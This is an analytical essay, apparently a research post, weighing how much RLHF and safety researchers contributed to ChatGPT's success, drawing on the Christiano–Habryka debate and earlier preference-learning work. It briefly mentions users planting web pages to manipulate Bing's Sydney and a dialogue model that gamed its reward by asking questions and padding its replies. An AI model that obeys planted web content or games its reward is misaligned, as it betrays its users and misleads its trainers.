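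The most specific warning comes from the recollection of Oliver Habryka, the critic who leads the team behind LessWrong and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra AI investment. In January 2023 he wrote that he had spent the previous two years telling people that human-feedback training was pushing on "commercialization bottlenecks", the obstacles that keep a capable model from becoming a product. He said the main question in those conversations was whether this was true, rather than whether somebody else would do the work anyway, because the same people also told him that it might well not happen without them.

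Habryka discussed this with Christiano a few times. As he remembered it, Christiano thought an effect as large as ChatGPT's was quite unlikely, mostly because more capability researchers would already have been working on the technique if the lack of it were holding back products. Habryka added that he might be misremembering the details, and that they might be worth checking because some of the discussion took place online.

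Christiano answered that his position "was and is" that somebody was definitely going to do it sooner or later. He added that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem, and that his team had done it before it was a big deal commercially. His answer is mostly about timing, and he didn't say how large an effect he had expected or whether he had used the argument Habryka remembered.

Habryka could easily remember his warnings as clearer than they were. The question from mid-2022 partly supports his account, since it shows that people were already making a related criticism. But it mentions dangerous capabilities, not commerce, so the only evidence of what he specifically predicted is still his own account.

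### If it was valuable, why wasn't everyone doing it?

The argument that Habryka remembered is worth testing separately, whoever made it, because people will be tempted to apply it to other techniques. An investor reasons similarly when doubting that a well-known share is obviously underpriced, because somebody would already have bought it if it were.

Say that someone starts out giving probability $p$ to the idea that a technique would remove a major commercial obstacle. If it would, there is some chance $q$ that capability researchers have noticed and are visibly working on it. If it wouldn't, assume that none of them are. Seeing nobody at work should then change the probability to

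$$P(\text{valuable} \mid \text{nobody is working on it}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{p\,(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

For illustration, if $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, the answer is about 4%, and the technique looks like a dead end. If $q = 0.3$ instead, the answer is about 23%, not far below the initial 30%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how confident one is that the industry would have noticed.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives reasons to think the AI industry often misses useful techniques. It argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, when people with the relevant information work to make them so. Few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write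 out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, knew about it for a few years while most of the well-funded industry missed it, even though it was easy to try. Once it became widely known, AI companies began training models to do it, and the models improved a good deal.

This is one example, which Conjecture chose because it fits, and the essay is not a forecast because it dates from February 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The example still makes a $q$ of 0.9 hard to defend. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* is earlier evidence for the same conclusion, since it was still urging capability researchers to take an interest after OpenAI had published its results. The post also proposed learning from user feedback after a product's release, which a company with many customers can do far better than anyone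 else.

Another problem with the efficiency argument is that it is unclear in this case who counts as a capability researcher. Members of Christiano's own team were already putting the method into OpenAI's products, so colleagues on the commercial side had no reason to duplicate the work. Throughout the two years of Habryka's warnings, a company with a commercial stake was developing the method, but the people doing so were called alignment researchers.

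The other problem is that human-feedback training depends so much on the underlying model that a company could sensibly have ignored it in 2018 and needed it in 2022. At best, the absence of rivals shows that a technique isn't worth much with the models available at the time, but a forecaster wants to know what it will be worth with later ones.

Christiano's reply to Habryka is consistent with this account. He claimed that few others were working on the technique and that they would have started soon. Both claims make sense if the technique was about to become valuable. Without that assumption they are in tension, because it is unclear why people who weren't interested in the technique would soon have become interested.

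### Scoring the expectations

People still dispute how much of ChatGPT's success human-feedback training explains, so any score for size is provisional.

| Expectation | When people held it | Direction | Size | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback costs too much to be practical | Before 2017, from a later recollection | Wrong | Far too low | None, but roughly right for language until 2019 or 2020 |
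| It is useful, but minor | 2021–22, from a later recollection | Right | Probably too low | None |
| It has to be useful, or developers won't adopt it | 2017–18, in dated documents | Right | None given | "Future" only |
| It removes a commercial bottleneck | 2021–22, from a later recollection | Right | Large, with no figure | None, but he thought it was already happening |

The sceptics deserve a little more credit than they get in the first row. They were right to focus on cost, and given the language models they had, it isn't clear that they should have concluded anything else. The third row is generous, because researchers can require a safety technique to be cheap without predicting that it will be. The requirement counts as a prediction mainly because of the remark about bottlenecks in the 2018 paper.

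Habryka's expectations look the most accurate, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The scale surprised even him, and he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after a February 2023 news report that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

Much like Leike and colleagues in 2018, he expected alignment research to help move machine learning out of the laboratory and into use. They hoped for this and gave it as a reason to do the research, while he thought it was a reason to be wary of it.

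## Why did ChatGPT's success surprise its makers?

Habryka had at least expected human-feedback training to have a large commercial effect. ChatGPT's makers seem to have expected a much smaller one, even though they could try the finished model and had years of ratings for similar ones.

### What OpenAI staff expected

On the day ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that language interfaces were going to be a big deal, but he called ChatGPT an early demo with a lot of limitations. He was right that language interfaces would become important, but he did not estimate how important. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the posts.

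The launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees didn't notice it. In an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, quoted in Willison (2023), an employee describes a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites some estimates of 100 million users in January 2023. Willison puts the number of monthly users in November 2025 at 800 million.

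OpenAI had nearly dropped the project. Willison also quotes a Forbes article from February 2023 in which Brockman says nobody at the company had thought the chatbot was really useful. Altman and his colleagues shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on among staff. In an OpenAI podcast (2025), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recalls that it was still unsure the night before the launch. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The podcast's host remembers Altman telling the staff Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would die down.

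Brockman had expected the excitement to come later, with GPT-4, according to Teo, in *ChatGPT just turned one*.

OpenAI's lack of preparation supports these accounts, though they are nearly all recollections and people may exaggerate their surprise after a product succeeds. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says on the podcast that nothing was set up to run a product. The company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and the site kept going down. OpenAI would probably have prepared better if it had expected tens of millions of users.

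Some of the team were more hopeful. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, three months after the launch. John Schulman, another co-founder, had expected a following but nothing like mainstream popularity. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said a private beta test had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. He still thought the odds were against it, which was a sensible but mistaken prediction given the track record of the many general-purpose chatbots before it.

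### Why good ratings didn't predict demand

OpenAI's raters mostly judged answers to prompts from customers who already used its models, so their judgments contained almost no information about people who had never tried one.

The size of a popular success also depends heavily on whether users tell other people. Suppose 10,000 people try a product, each of them brings in $k$ others on average, and each newcomer does the same. If $k$ is below 1, the total levels off at

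$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-k}$$

which is 100,000 people for $k = 0.9$. If $k$ is 1.1, the total never levels off, and after 50 rounds it is about 12.8 million. These numbers are invented, and real growth eventually runs out of people, but they show how a small difference in what users do can separate a modest product from a huge one. Nobody can work out $k$ from the fact that raters prefer one model to another 70% or 85% of the time. Leike told Heaven that the team would love to know what was driving ChatGPT's spread, and that "honestly, we don't understand".

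OpenAI's staff also underestimated ChatGPT because they compared it with models they already knew, while most of the public had never used a model of this kind. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference between ChatGPT and the models OpenAI already offered. Chen said that people who build models get used to them so quickly that they struggle to see them as a newcomer would. Someone who had worked for most of a year with GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, would have noticed its remaining faults.

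Sutskever's ten questions were a demanding test for similar reasons. A 50% success rate on hard questions would be disastrous for a medical reference work, but it matters much less to someone who wants a limerick or a draft of an email and can see at once whether the result is good. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a single false statement became a serious problem for Microsoft and Google because people expect a search engine to be right.

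The team couldn't have learned from more ratings how many people were waiting for a model that was easier to use. They might have learned it from a larger public trial, which is in effect what the launch was.

### What was new about ChatGPT

Habryka wrote in January 2023 that human-feedback training was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That overstates it, because ChatGPT also had a stronger base model, was trained on added examples of conversation, and was released as a chatbot that anyone could use for free.

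Christiano replied to Habryka that capabilities had risen significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. He is probably right that ChatGPT needed a model about as good as GPT-3.5. But Leike told Heaven that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year, with no comparable public reaction, so the base model can't be the whole explanation.

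**Free access and the chat window.** OpenAI hadn't offered the earlier models to the general public. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compares ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, a 1994 web browser. Browsers had existed since 1990, but most people discovered the internet only when Netscape made it easy. One commenter in the discussion with Christiano and Habryka thought free access and the chat window explained most of the excitement, and that a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a chatbot made from clever prompts and imitation.

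Free access alone doesn't explain ChatGPT's success either. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Meta put its language model Galactica online and quickly withdrew it because it produced so much false information. According to Teo, Fedus later described this as part of the background to OpenAI's low expectations.

Fedus told Heaven that the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a bit, and that the data had a big positive effect. This is the closest thing to inside evidence about the cause, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Christiano was willing to bet that OpenAI had used written example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning. Leike described people comparing pairs of ChatGPT's responses, which produces data for a reward model. If both are right, the conversational data improved both the supervised fine-tuning and the reward model.

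Users' impressions don't help much in separating the causes. One commenter had run several informal Turing tests, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human, on an earlier GPT-3.5 model and found the results unimpressive. To the same commenter, ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day it came out. Another mainly noticed that ChatGPT could keep track of a longer conversation, and didn't think human feedback had anything to do with this.

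These ingredients also depend on each other, so it makes little sense to divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100. If removing either the good base model or the public website would have made ChatGPT fail, then each was, in that sense, responsible for all of the success. It is more useful to ask how much worse ChatGPT would have done, with the same base model, website and price, if OpenAI had replaced the reinforcement learning with the best available alternative.

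### Two models from the same family

Comparing two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models comes close to isolating the effect of the reinforcement-learning step. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

The later model's improvements included higher-quality writing, longer answers and better handling of complex instructions, according to *SALMON* (2023), a paper on training AI systems with little human supervision. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) measured the improvement on a demanding task. Models summarised 100 news articles, each with its own instruction, such as to present one person's experiences as a timeline. Annotators ranked five summaries of each article, four from AI models and one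 edited by people. A summary scored 5 if no other ranked above it, and lost a point for each one that did.

| Model | Overall quality | Leaves out little that matters | Adds little that's irrelevant | Summaries consistent with the article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 3.44 | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 71% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 2.90 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 80% |
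| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 86% |

On average, the supervised model's summary ranked below about 2.7 of the other four, compared with 1.8 for the model with reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the second model leaving out less. The difference in accuracy is seven summaries in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

Christiano had called the difference between the two models modest, based on other head-to-head comparisons he had seen. The difference here looks larger, though its size depends on the task. Liu and colleagues note that on ordinary news summaries, where there is less to get wrong, earlier research found factual errors in only 1–2% of the supervised model's output.

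The third row makes it harder to explain ChatGPT's popularity with scores like these. Annotators ranked summaries from a version of the model that ran ChatGPT below those from text-davinci-003, which was known mainly to developers. The main reason was that the ChatGPT model added irrelevant material.

The comparison between 002 and 003 is also imperfect. OpenAI wrote in its notes on its models that it generally used the best data available at the time, so the two may differ in more than the last training step. The supervised model had also learned from human feedback in a sense, since OpenAI trained it to imitate both human-written answers and model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. The gap between 002 and 003 therefore measures what reinforcement learning adds once a company is already collecting human ratings. It doesn't measure how the product would have done without any ratings.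 Some of the disagreement may arise because people use "RLHF" both for the reinforcement-learning step and for any training on human ratings.

### Bing and the cost of bad answers

Habryka thought human-feedback training gave developers finer control, including over whether a chatbot says something scandalous, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. This is a better argument than one based on the average quality of answers. Another commenter guessed that supervised and human-feedback training differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well it avoids bad answers.

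The team's comments to Heaven give this some support. Agarwal said that ChatGPT learned to refuse many requests automatically, through its training on human preferences. Schulman said OpenAI was ready to release the model as long as it was more factual and safer than what was already available, and limited tests suggested that it was slightly better on both. If reinforcement learning produced that improvement, it may have mattered more for the decision to launch than for what users thought afterwards. But OpenAI may not have needed reinforcement learning to launch, since it had been selling a supervised model to developers for months, and trainers can also teach a model to refuse by writing example refusals.

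In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment. Microsoft had just launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known by its code name Sydney, that became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft built Sydney without reinforcement learning from human feedback. If Gwern was right, Habryka concluded, Sydney showed what a company gets from a few months' work with the next best method. He called the result "economically unviable".

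Christiano accepted the guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, but he drew a different conclusion, that Sydney showed the effect of poor supervised training and that good supervised training would have done much better. He pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, did not, and neither had used reinforcement learning.

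Gwern also pointed out that Sydney could search the web, and that users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. ChatGPT wasn't exposed to this kind of attack. The two chatbots probably had different base models too. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on a next-generation model that Microsoft had customised for search, and that it incorporated advances from ChatGPT. "Advances from ChatGPT" is vague, but it hardly supports the idea that Sydney had none of ChatGPT's training.

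Sydney is good evidence that a strong base model and a chat window don't guarantee an acceptable product, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the key claim about its training is a guess. Habryka thought the data-quality explanation was plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that Sydney would still fail in much worse ways than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

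### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka's $10 billion estimate covered the whole industry, including what Google would spend internally in response to ChatGPT. It is separate from Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, which MIT Technology Review reported around the same time.

He later explained how he would defend the figure. He started from his total of $200–500 billion for AI investment in 2023 and guessed it could vary by about 50% from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to how well particular products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which he found believable for the biggest AI product in years.

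Christiano first objected that effects of this size, added up over everything else that mattered, would come to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later noticed that this was a mistake in Habryka's favour. When independent causes push a total up or down, their squares add up, rather than the effects themselves. With amounts in billions of dollars,

$$100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$$

so a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would produce a typical variation of only $100 billion. There is room for many more $10 billion causes than simple addition suggests.

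The total is the weakest number. Another commenter thought it was much too high because it would require the big technology companies to hire tens of thousands of people in a year. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. By Habryka's method, that would leave only $12.5 billion for all products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80% of it.

An extra $10 billion is a 2–5% rise on Habryka's total. Christiano guessed that this would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for ChatGPT as a whole, which allows for other effects such as more people entering the field. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building advanced AI, which he thought made it three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. He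 also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole, not for human-feedback training alone. Habryka credited human-feedback training with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which implies that human feedback accounted for a small part of his one to four weeks, perhaps a few days. Their estimates were within a factor of about eight for ChatGPT but much further apart for human-feedback training.

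Christiano also doubted that the launch had created the investment. He thought people had underestimated language models until ChatGPT drew attention to what they could do, and that people would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Brockman's expectation fits this view. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if Christiano was right, the launch made the excitement start about three and a half months earlier. But much of GPT-4's audience came from ChatGPT, and without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 mainly to developers, as it had with GPT-3.

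In a footnote added long after his essay came out, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover his early work on language models as well as human feedback, so they can't be compared directly with Habryka's estimate in weeks. He still thought people overestimated the practical effect of human feedback relative to the alternatives.

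### What would settle it

The disagreement over weeks depends on guesses about the whole AI industry and may never be resolved. Whether ChatGPT needed reinforcement learning is an easier question, and some of the evidence to answer it probably exists.

| Evidence | Favours Habryka if... | Favours Christiano if... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal tests of dialogue models in 2022 | supervised versions were too unreliable to release | testers liked them almost as much |
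| Microsoft's training records for Sydney | it had good supervised training and no reinforcement learning | its supervised data were poor |
| The training behind Character.AI, a popular chatbot service | it relied on reinforcement learning | prompts and supervised dialogues were enough |
| A trial that gives new users one of two chatbots at random | far fewer keep using the supervised one, or it fails badly under attack | both keep about as many users |

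The trial would need the same base model, interface and spending on human labour for both chatbots. It should also measure how often each chatbot produces something its owner would have to apologise for, since the case for reinforcement learning is strongest on that measure. The trial couldn't recreate the public of November 2022, most of whom had never talked to a chatbot that worked. OpenAI's records from that autumn would be better evidence, especially if they show whether the team considered launching a supervised version.

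## Would human-feedback training have arrived without safety researchers?

Even if ChatGPT couldn't have succeeded without reinforcement learning from human ratings, safety researchers would deserve little of the credit or blame if somebody else was about to develop the method. Most of the ideas behind it were older than the safety work, and by 2019 two university groups were training language systems in much the same way.

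### Learning from preferences before 2017

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a predicted choice, was 65 years old when Christiano and colleagues used it. Other researchers had also trained machines on human judgments before them. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed from 2009, learned a reward function from a person's feedback. It worked on tasks simple enough for the machine to learn good behaviour quickly.

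Other researchers worked with comparisons. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of robots in *APRIL* (2012). Nobody could demonstrate the right behaviour or write a reward for a single robot when the goal was the behaviour of the whole swarm, but a person could watch two attempts and say which was better. In their method, the person compared each new attempt with the best one so far. The algorithm then updated its estimate of what the person wanted and searched for a behaviour likely to do better.

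About 15 of these rankings were enough to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. But the two tasks were small, driving a simulated car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. The neural networks had 37 and 397 parameters, and a program stood in for the human expert.

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) gave the field a formal framework. Its system learned to rank the actions available in a given situation, and it too got its preferences from measured results instead of people. By 2016, the method in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann) could learn continuous control from a small number of preferences.

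The field was big enough for a 46-page review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). Most practical applications were in robotics and board games. In one, a robot arm learned to hand a bottle comfortably to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. Methods that searched directly for good parameters typically handled fewer than a hundred parameters. The survey went to the journal six months before the 2017 paper came out, and the published version lists that paper among the 15 entries in a table of methods.

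These researchers mostly wanted to save engineers the trouble of designing rewards, but they worried about some of the same failures as safety researchers. Wirth and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no dirt, and so might cover the dirt up. They cite a 2016 paper by safety researchers for the general problem. People outside AI safety therefore had similar reasons to want the method, which makes it a bit artificial to ask what would have happened "without safety researchers".

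### What the 2017 paper added

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested their method only on simulated feedback. The contribution of Christiano's team was to make the approach work with deep neural networks, on robots with dozens of moving parts instead of tasks with four. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a review of the field, describes the contribution the same way.

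Akrour's group had asked people to judge whole attempts, so it put a lot of mathematics into choosing which attempt to show next. Christiano and colleagues asked about clips of a second or two, and collected around a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times as much human time. They also tried to pick the most informative clips, but on some tasks their selection method made the results worse. Asking many quick questions seems to have mattered more than choosing them carefully.

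Somebody else could well have taken this step. The paper describes its method as part of a "recent trend" of scaling up reward learning to large neural networks, and cites several groups that had done so in 2016 and 2017 with related methods, such as inferring a goal from demonstrations. Doing the same with human comparisons was a natural next project for a laboratory with enough computing power.

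### Translation, summaries and chatbots

Language researchers were also approaching the method. Ziegler and colleagues list many earlier projects that trained language systems by reinforcement learning, mostly on automatic scores. In translation, the usual score was BLEU, which counts the phrases that a machine's translation shares with a human one. In 2017 Khanh Nguyen and colleagues distorted BLEU scores to imitate human raters' errors, and in 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system on real human evaluations.

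The closest parallel to OpenAI's work is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which came out in the same month as Ziegler and colleagues' paper. Summarising systems were usually trained on ROUGE, a score much like BLEU. Böhm and colleagues found that, about 60% of the time, people disagreed that a summary with a high ROUGE score was good. So they trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, which another team had collected for a different purpose. Their best-performing training objective was the pairwise loss that OpenAI used for its reward models. They then used the reward model to train two summarising systems by reinforcement learning.

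In a small test with 20 articles, people preferred the summaries from one of these systems 75% of the time and those from the same system trained on ROUGE 15% of the time. The other system, which selected whole sentences, needed a small extra reward for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, the same simple strategy that beat OpenAI's model that year.

Böhm and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper. Most of them worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as did Wirth and Fürnkranz, and in 2018 three of them had published a summarising tool called APRIL, the same name as Akrour's algorithm. The idea seems to have spread from robotics to language without the involvement of a safety team. Böhm and colleagues suggested applying it next to translation and dialogue.

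Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already used human feedback to train chatbots at MIT (*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, 2019). They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected about 14,000 exchanges, and rewarded new models for signs that users were pleased. These signs included positive sentiment, longer conversations, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". Users could also vote on individual replies, but they voted too rarely for this to be much use.

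A model trained only to maximise these rewards asked a question every turn and made every reply as long as possible. Jaques and colleagues prevented this with a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Jaques had used the same penalty in 2017 with rewards based on music theory, and Ziegler and colleagues say they took their penalty from her work. So one of the main terms in OpenAI's training objective came from outside its safety team.

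The MIT work cites the 2017 paper, as an example of explicit feedback that wouldn't scale, so it was less independent than the Darmstadt work. Its results were also weaker. Its best models drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained chatbot, but people didn't rate conversations with them any higher. A company that arrived at human-feedback training this way might have ended up optimising for how long users kept talking, since it could measure that for free.

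Both projects were small. Böhm and colleagues didn't fine-tune their underlying language model, partly because it would have taken too much computing power, and Jaques and colleagues used an older type of network than GPT-2. The projects are good evidence that researchers would have had the idea by 2019 without OpenAI, but they provide little evidence about who would have spent the money to apply it to a model the size of GPT-3.

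### Other ways to do the same job

A company without human-feedback training could also have built its assistant some other way. Christiano thought that if people hadn't adopted the technique, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many standard language tasks written as instructions, was already available. Google's FLAN collection of 2021 is an example. The method needs neither human comparisons of outputs nor a reward model, but the comparison with InstructGPT had shown that it was a weak substitute for what OpenAI's customers wanted. Supervised training on good conversations was probably a better substitute. Google's LaMDA had no reinforcement learning in early 2022, and one commenter in the forum discussion said it didn't repeat itself as Bing's chatbot later did.

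Other substitutes depend on earlier human-feedback work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and reports equal or better results on summaries and short dialogues. It does this by running the earlier mathematics backwards. In human-feedback training, the scores determine the best possible model $\pi$, given a starting model $\pi_0$. One can therefore work out the gap between two scores from the models alone:

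$$r_A - r_B = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

Putting this gap into the reward model's loss gives a loss for training the language model itself. If $\beta = 0.5$, and training has doubled the probability of the answer people chose and halved that of the one they rejected, the gap is $0.5 \log 4$, or about 0.69. The model then implicitly predicts that people will choose the first answer two times in three. The loss is about 0.41, down from 0.69 before training.

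This is much simpler than reinforcement learning, but it still needs human comparisons and starts from the objective OpenAI had used. It also came out six months after ChatGPT. The method that did best in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) depends on human-feedback work too. During pretraining, it labels text with preference scores from a reward model so that the language model learns what higher- and lower-scoring text looks like. Somebody might have discovered either method directly, but both built on earlier work, so neither is evidence that the earlier work was unnecessary.

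### The argument that somebody would have done it anyway

Christiano begins his case for replaceability by observing that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should usually be small too. This is a reasonable starting point, but human-feedback training isn't typical safety research. People ask about it because it turned out to be so useful, and an average over all safety projects is a poor guide to the most successful one. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn the general rule.

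Christiano argued more specifically that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway. Schulman was a reinforcement-learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Based on conversations at OpenAI before he began the work, Christiano also thought it was never plausible that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models.

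Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman cared about safety too. Habryka thought Schulman wouldn't have worked on the technique if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka would have been more impressed by teams at organisations with no link to Christiano. Anthropic, the one other lab he could name, had too many former OpenAI employees to count as independent. A DeepMind system wouldn't have been independent evidence either, because DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper and Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team, later moved to DeepMind.

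Another critic argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed the technique anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner, so work can have an effect even if its result was inevitable. But the same reasoning applies to the harm, because if early work gave safety researchers a head start on the next problem, it may have given product teams one too.

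The two head starts needn't be equally long, because a technique can't improve products until the underlying models are good enough. If the technique arrives at time $T_{\text{safety}}$ with safety researchers and $T_{\text{others}}$ without them, and becomes commercially useful at $T_{\text{useful}}$, then products gain

$$\max\big(0,\; T_{\text{others}} - \max(T_{\text{safety}}, T_{\text{useful}})\big)$$

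Suppose safety researchers finish in 2020 and the technique becomes useful in 2022. If others would have finished in 2021, the safety researchers' work moves research ahead by a year but doesn't bring products any sooner. If others would have finished in 2023, it moves research ahead by three years and products by one. Christiano claims that his team worked on the technique before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. In these terms, he is claiming that the gap between $T_{\text{useful}}$ and $T_{\text{others}}$ was short.

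### How long would the delay have been?

OpenAI's pace gives a rough idea of how long the work takes. The company took 28 months to go from its first language results, in September 2019, to making InstructGPT the default in January 2022. The last 16 of those months came after its much better summaries of September 2020.

GPT-3's release in mid-2020 would have given a team with no safety researchers a good reason to start work from the Darmstadt and MIT papers. If the work took 16 to 28 months and began at once, the team would have finished between about October 2021 and October 2022. If the team hesitated for a year, it might have finished as late as October 2023. The delay, compared with what happened, would have been between zero and 21 months.

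The low end looks too optimistic, because outsiders moved slowly even with OpenAI's code and published results to work from. OpenAI released code for a small version of the method in 2019 and published strong results in 2020. More than two years later, Habryka could find no independent company using the method. He may have missed some, since companies don't announce everything they build, and few had much reason to hurry before ChatGPT. Still, given this record, it seems unlikely that a rival would have matched OpenAI's date without OpenAI's papers. A delay of six months to two years is more plausible, and a longer one is possible.

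| If there had been no safety team... | Likely delay | What the estimate rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| and OpenAI's other reinforcement-learning specialists had built it | A few months to a year | Christiano's view of Schulman, which Habryka disputes |
| and a company with no link to OpenAI or DeepMind had built it | One to two years, perhaps more | OpenAI's own pace, and how few outsiders had built it by late 2022 |
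| and companies had relied on supervised training | Little or none for an assistant of some kind | LaMDA and OpenAI's own supervised models |

The last row matters because a year's delay to the technique could have set the product back by less than a year. If supervised training would have given users 80% of the improvement, a year without reinforcement learning would have been equivalent to losing the whole improvement for about two and a half months. At 30%, it would have been equivalent to losing it for more than eight months. The percentages are only illustrations, but Christiano would put the true figure nearer 80% and Habryka nearer 30%. Even if they agreed on when a rival would have built the technique, they would still disagree about how much its absence would have slowed the industry.

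## Was the commercial value in the idea or in the know-how?

Rivals had access to the idea, which had been public since June 2017, so how long one would have needed depends on what else it lacked. Weak language models explain the first few years of delay, but not why outsiders were still so slow after OpenAI's good results on summaries in 2020.

In *Llama 2*, Meta's account of how it built its own chatbot, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote that several public pretrained models already matched GPT-3, but none could replace ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. They pointed to the heavy fine-tuning behind those products, which is expensive and often hard for others to reproduce. Some of what outsiders lacked was therefore know-how, the things a team has to learn before a published method works.

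### Getting the training to run

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes what it calls the first open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models trained on human feedback write better summaries. The reproduction came three and a half years after the original. The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, many of them trivial to do but easy to miss.

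One detail is how a model learns to stop writing. A language model ends a text by producing a special end marker, and the reward model's score is valid only at that marker. Programmers often use the same marker as padding to bring short texts up to a standard length. Training software ignores padding, so a model trained this way doesn't learn to produce the marker. It often keeps writing, and a summary without an end marker has no valid score. The 2019 paper describes giving a fixed score in a similar step, so Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave every such summary a score of −1. They also found a small misprint in one of the 2020 paper's formulas by checking it against OpenAI's code.

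Small mistakes add up. Suppose that 20 details all matter and a careful newcomer gets each one right with 95% probability. The chance of getting everything right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

and even at 99% per detail it is only about 0.82. Real teams do better than this, since some details hardly matter and testing catches many errors. But the symptoms can be misleading. In two runs with a one-billion-parameter model, the quantity that the training maximises went up as it should, while GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The model had started running its words together without spaces. A team that got this result in 2020 could easily have blamed the method.

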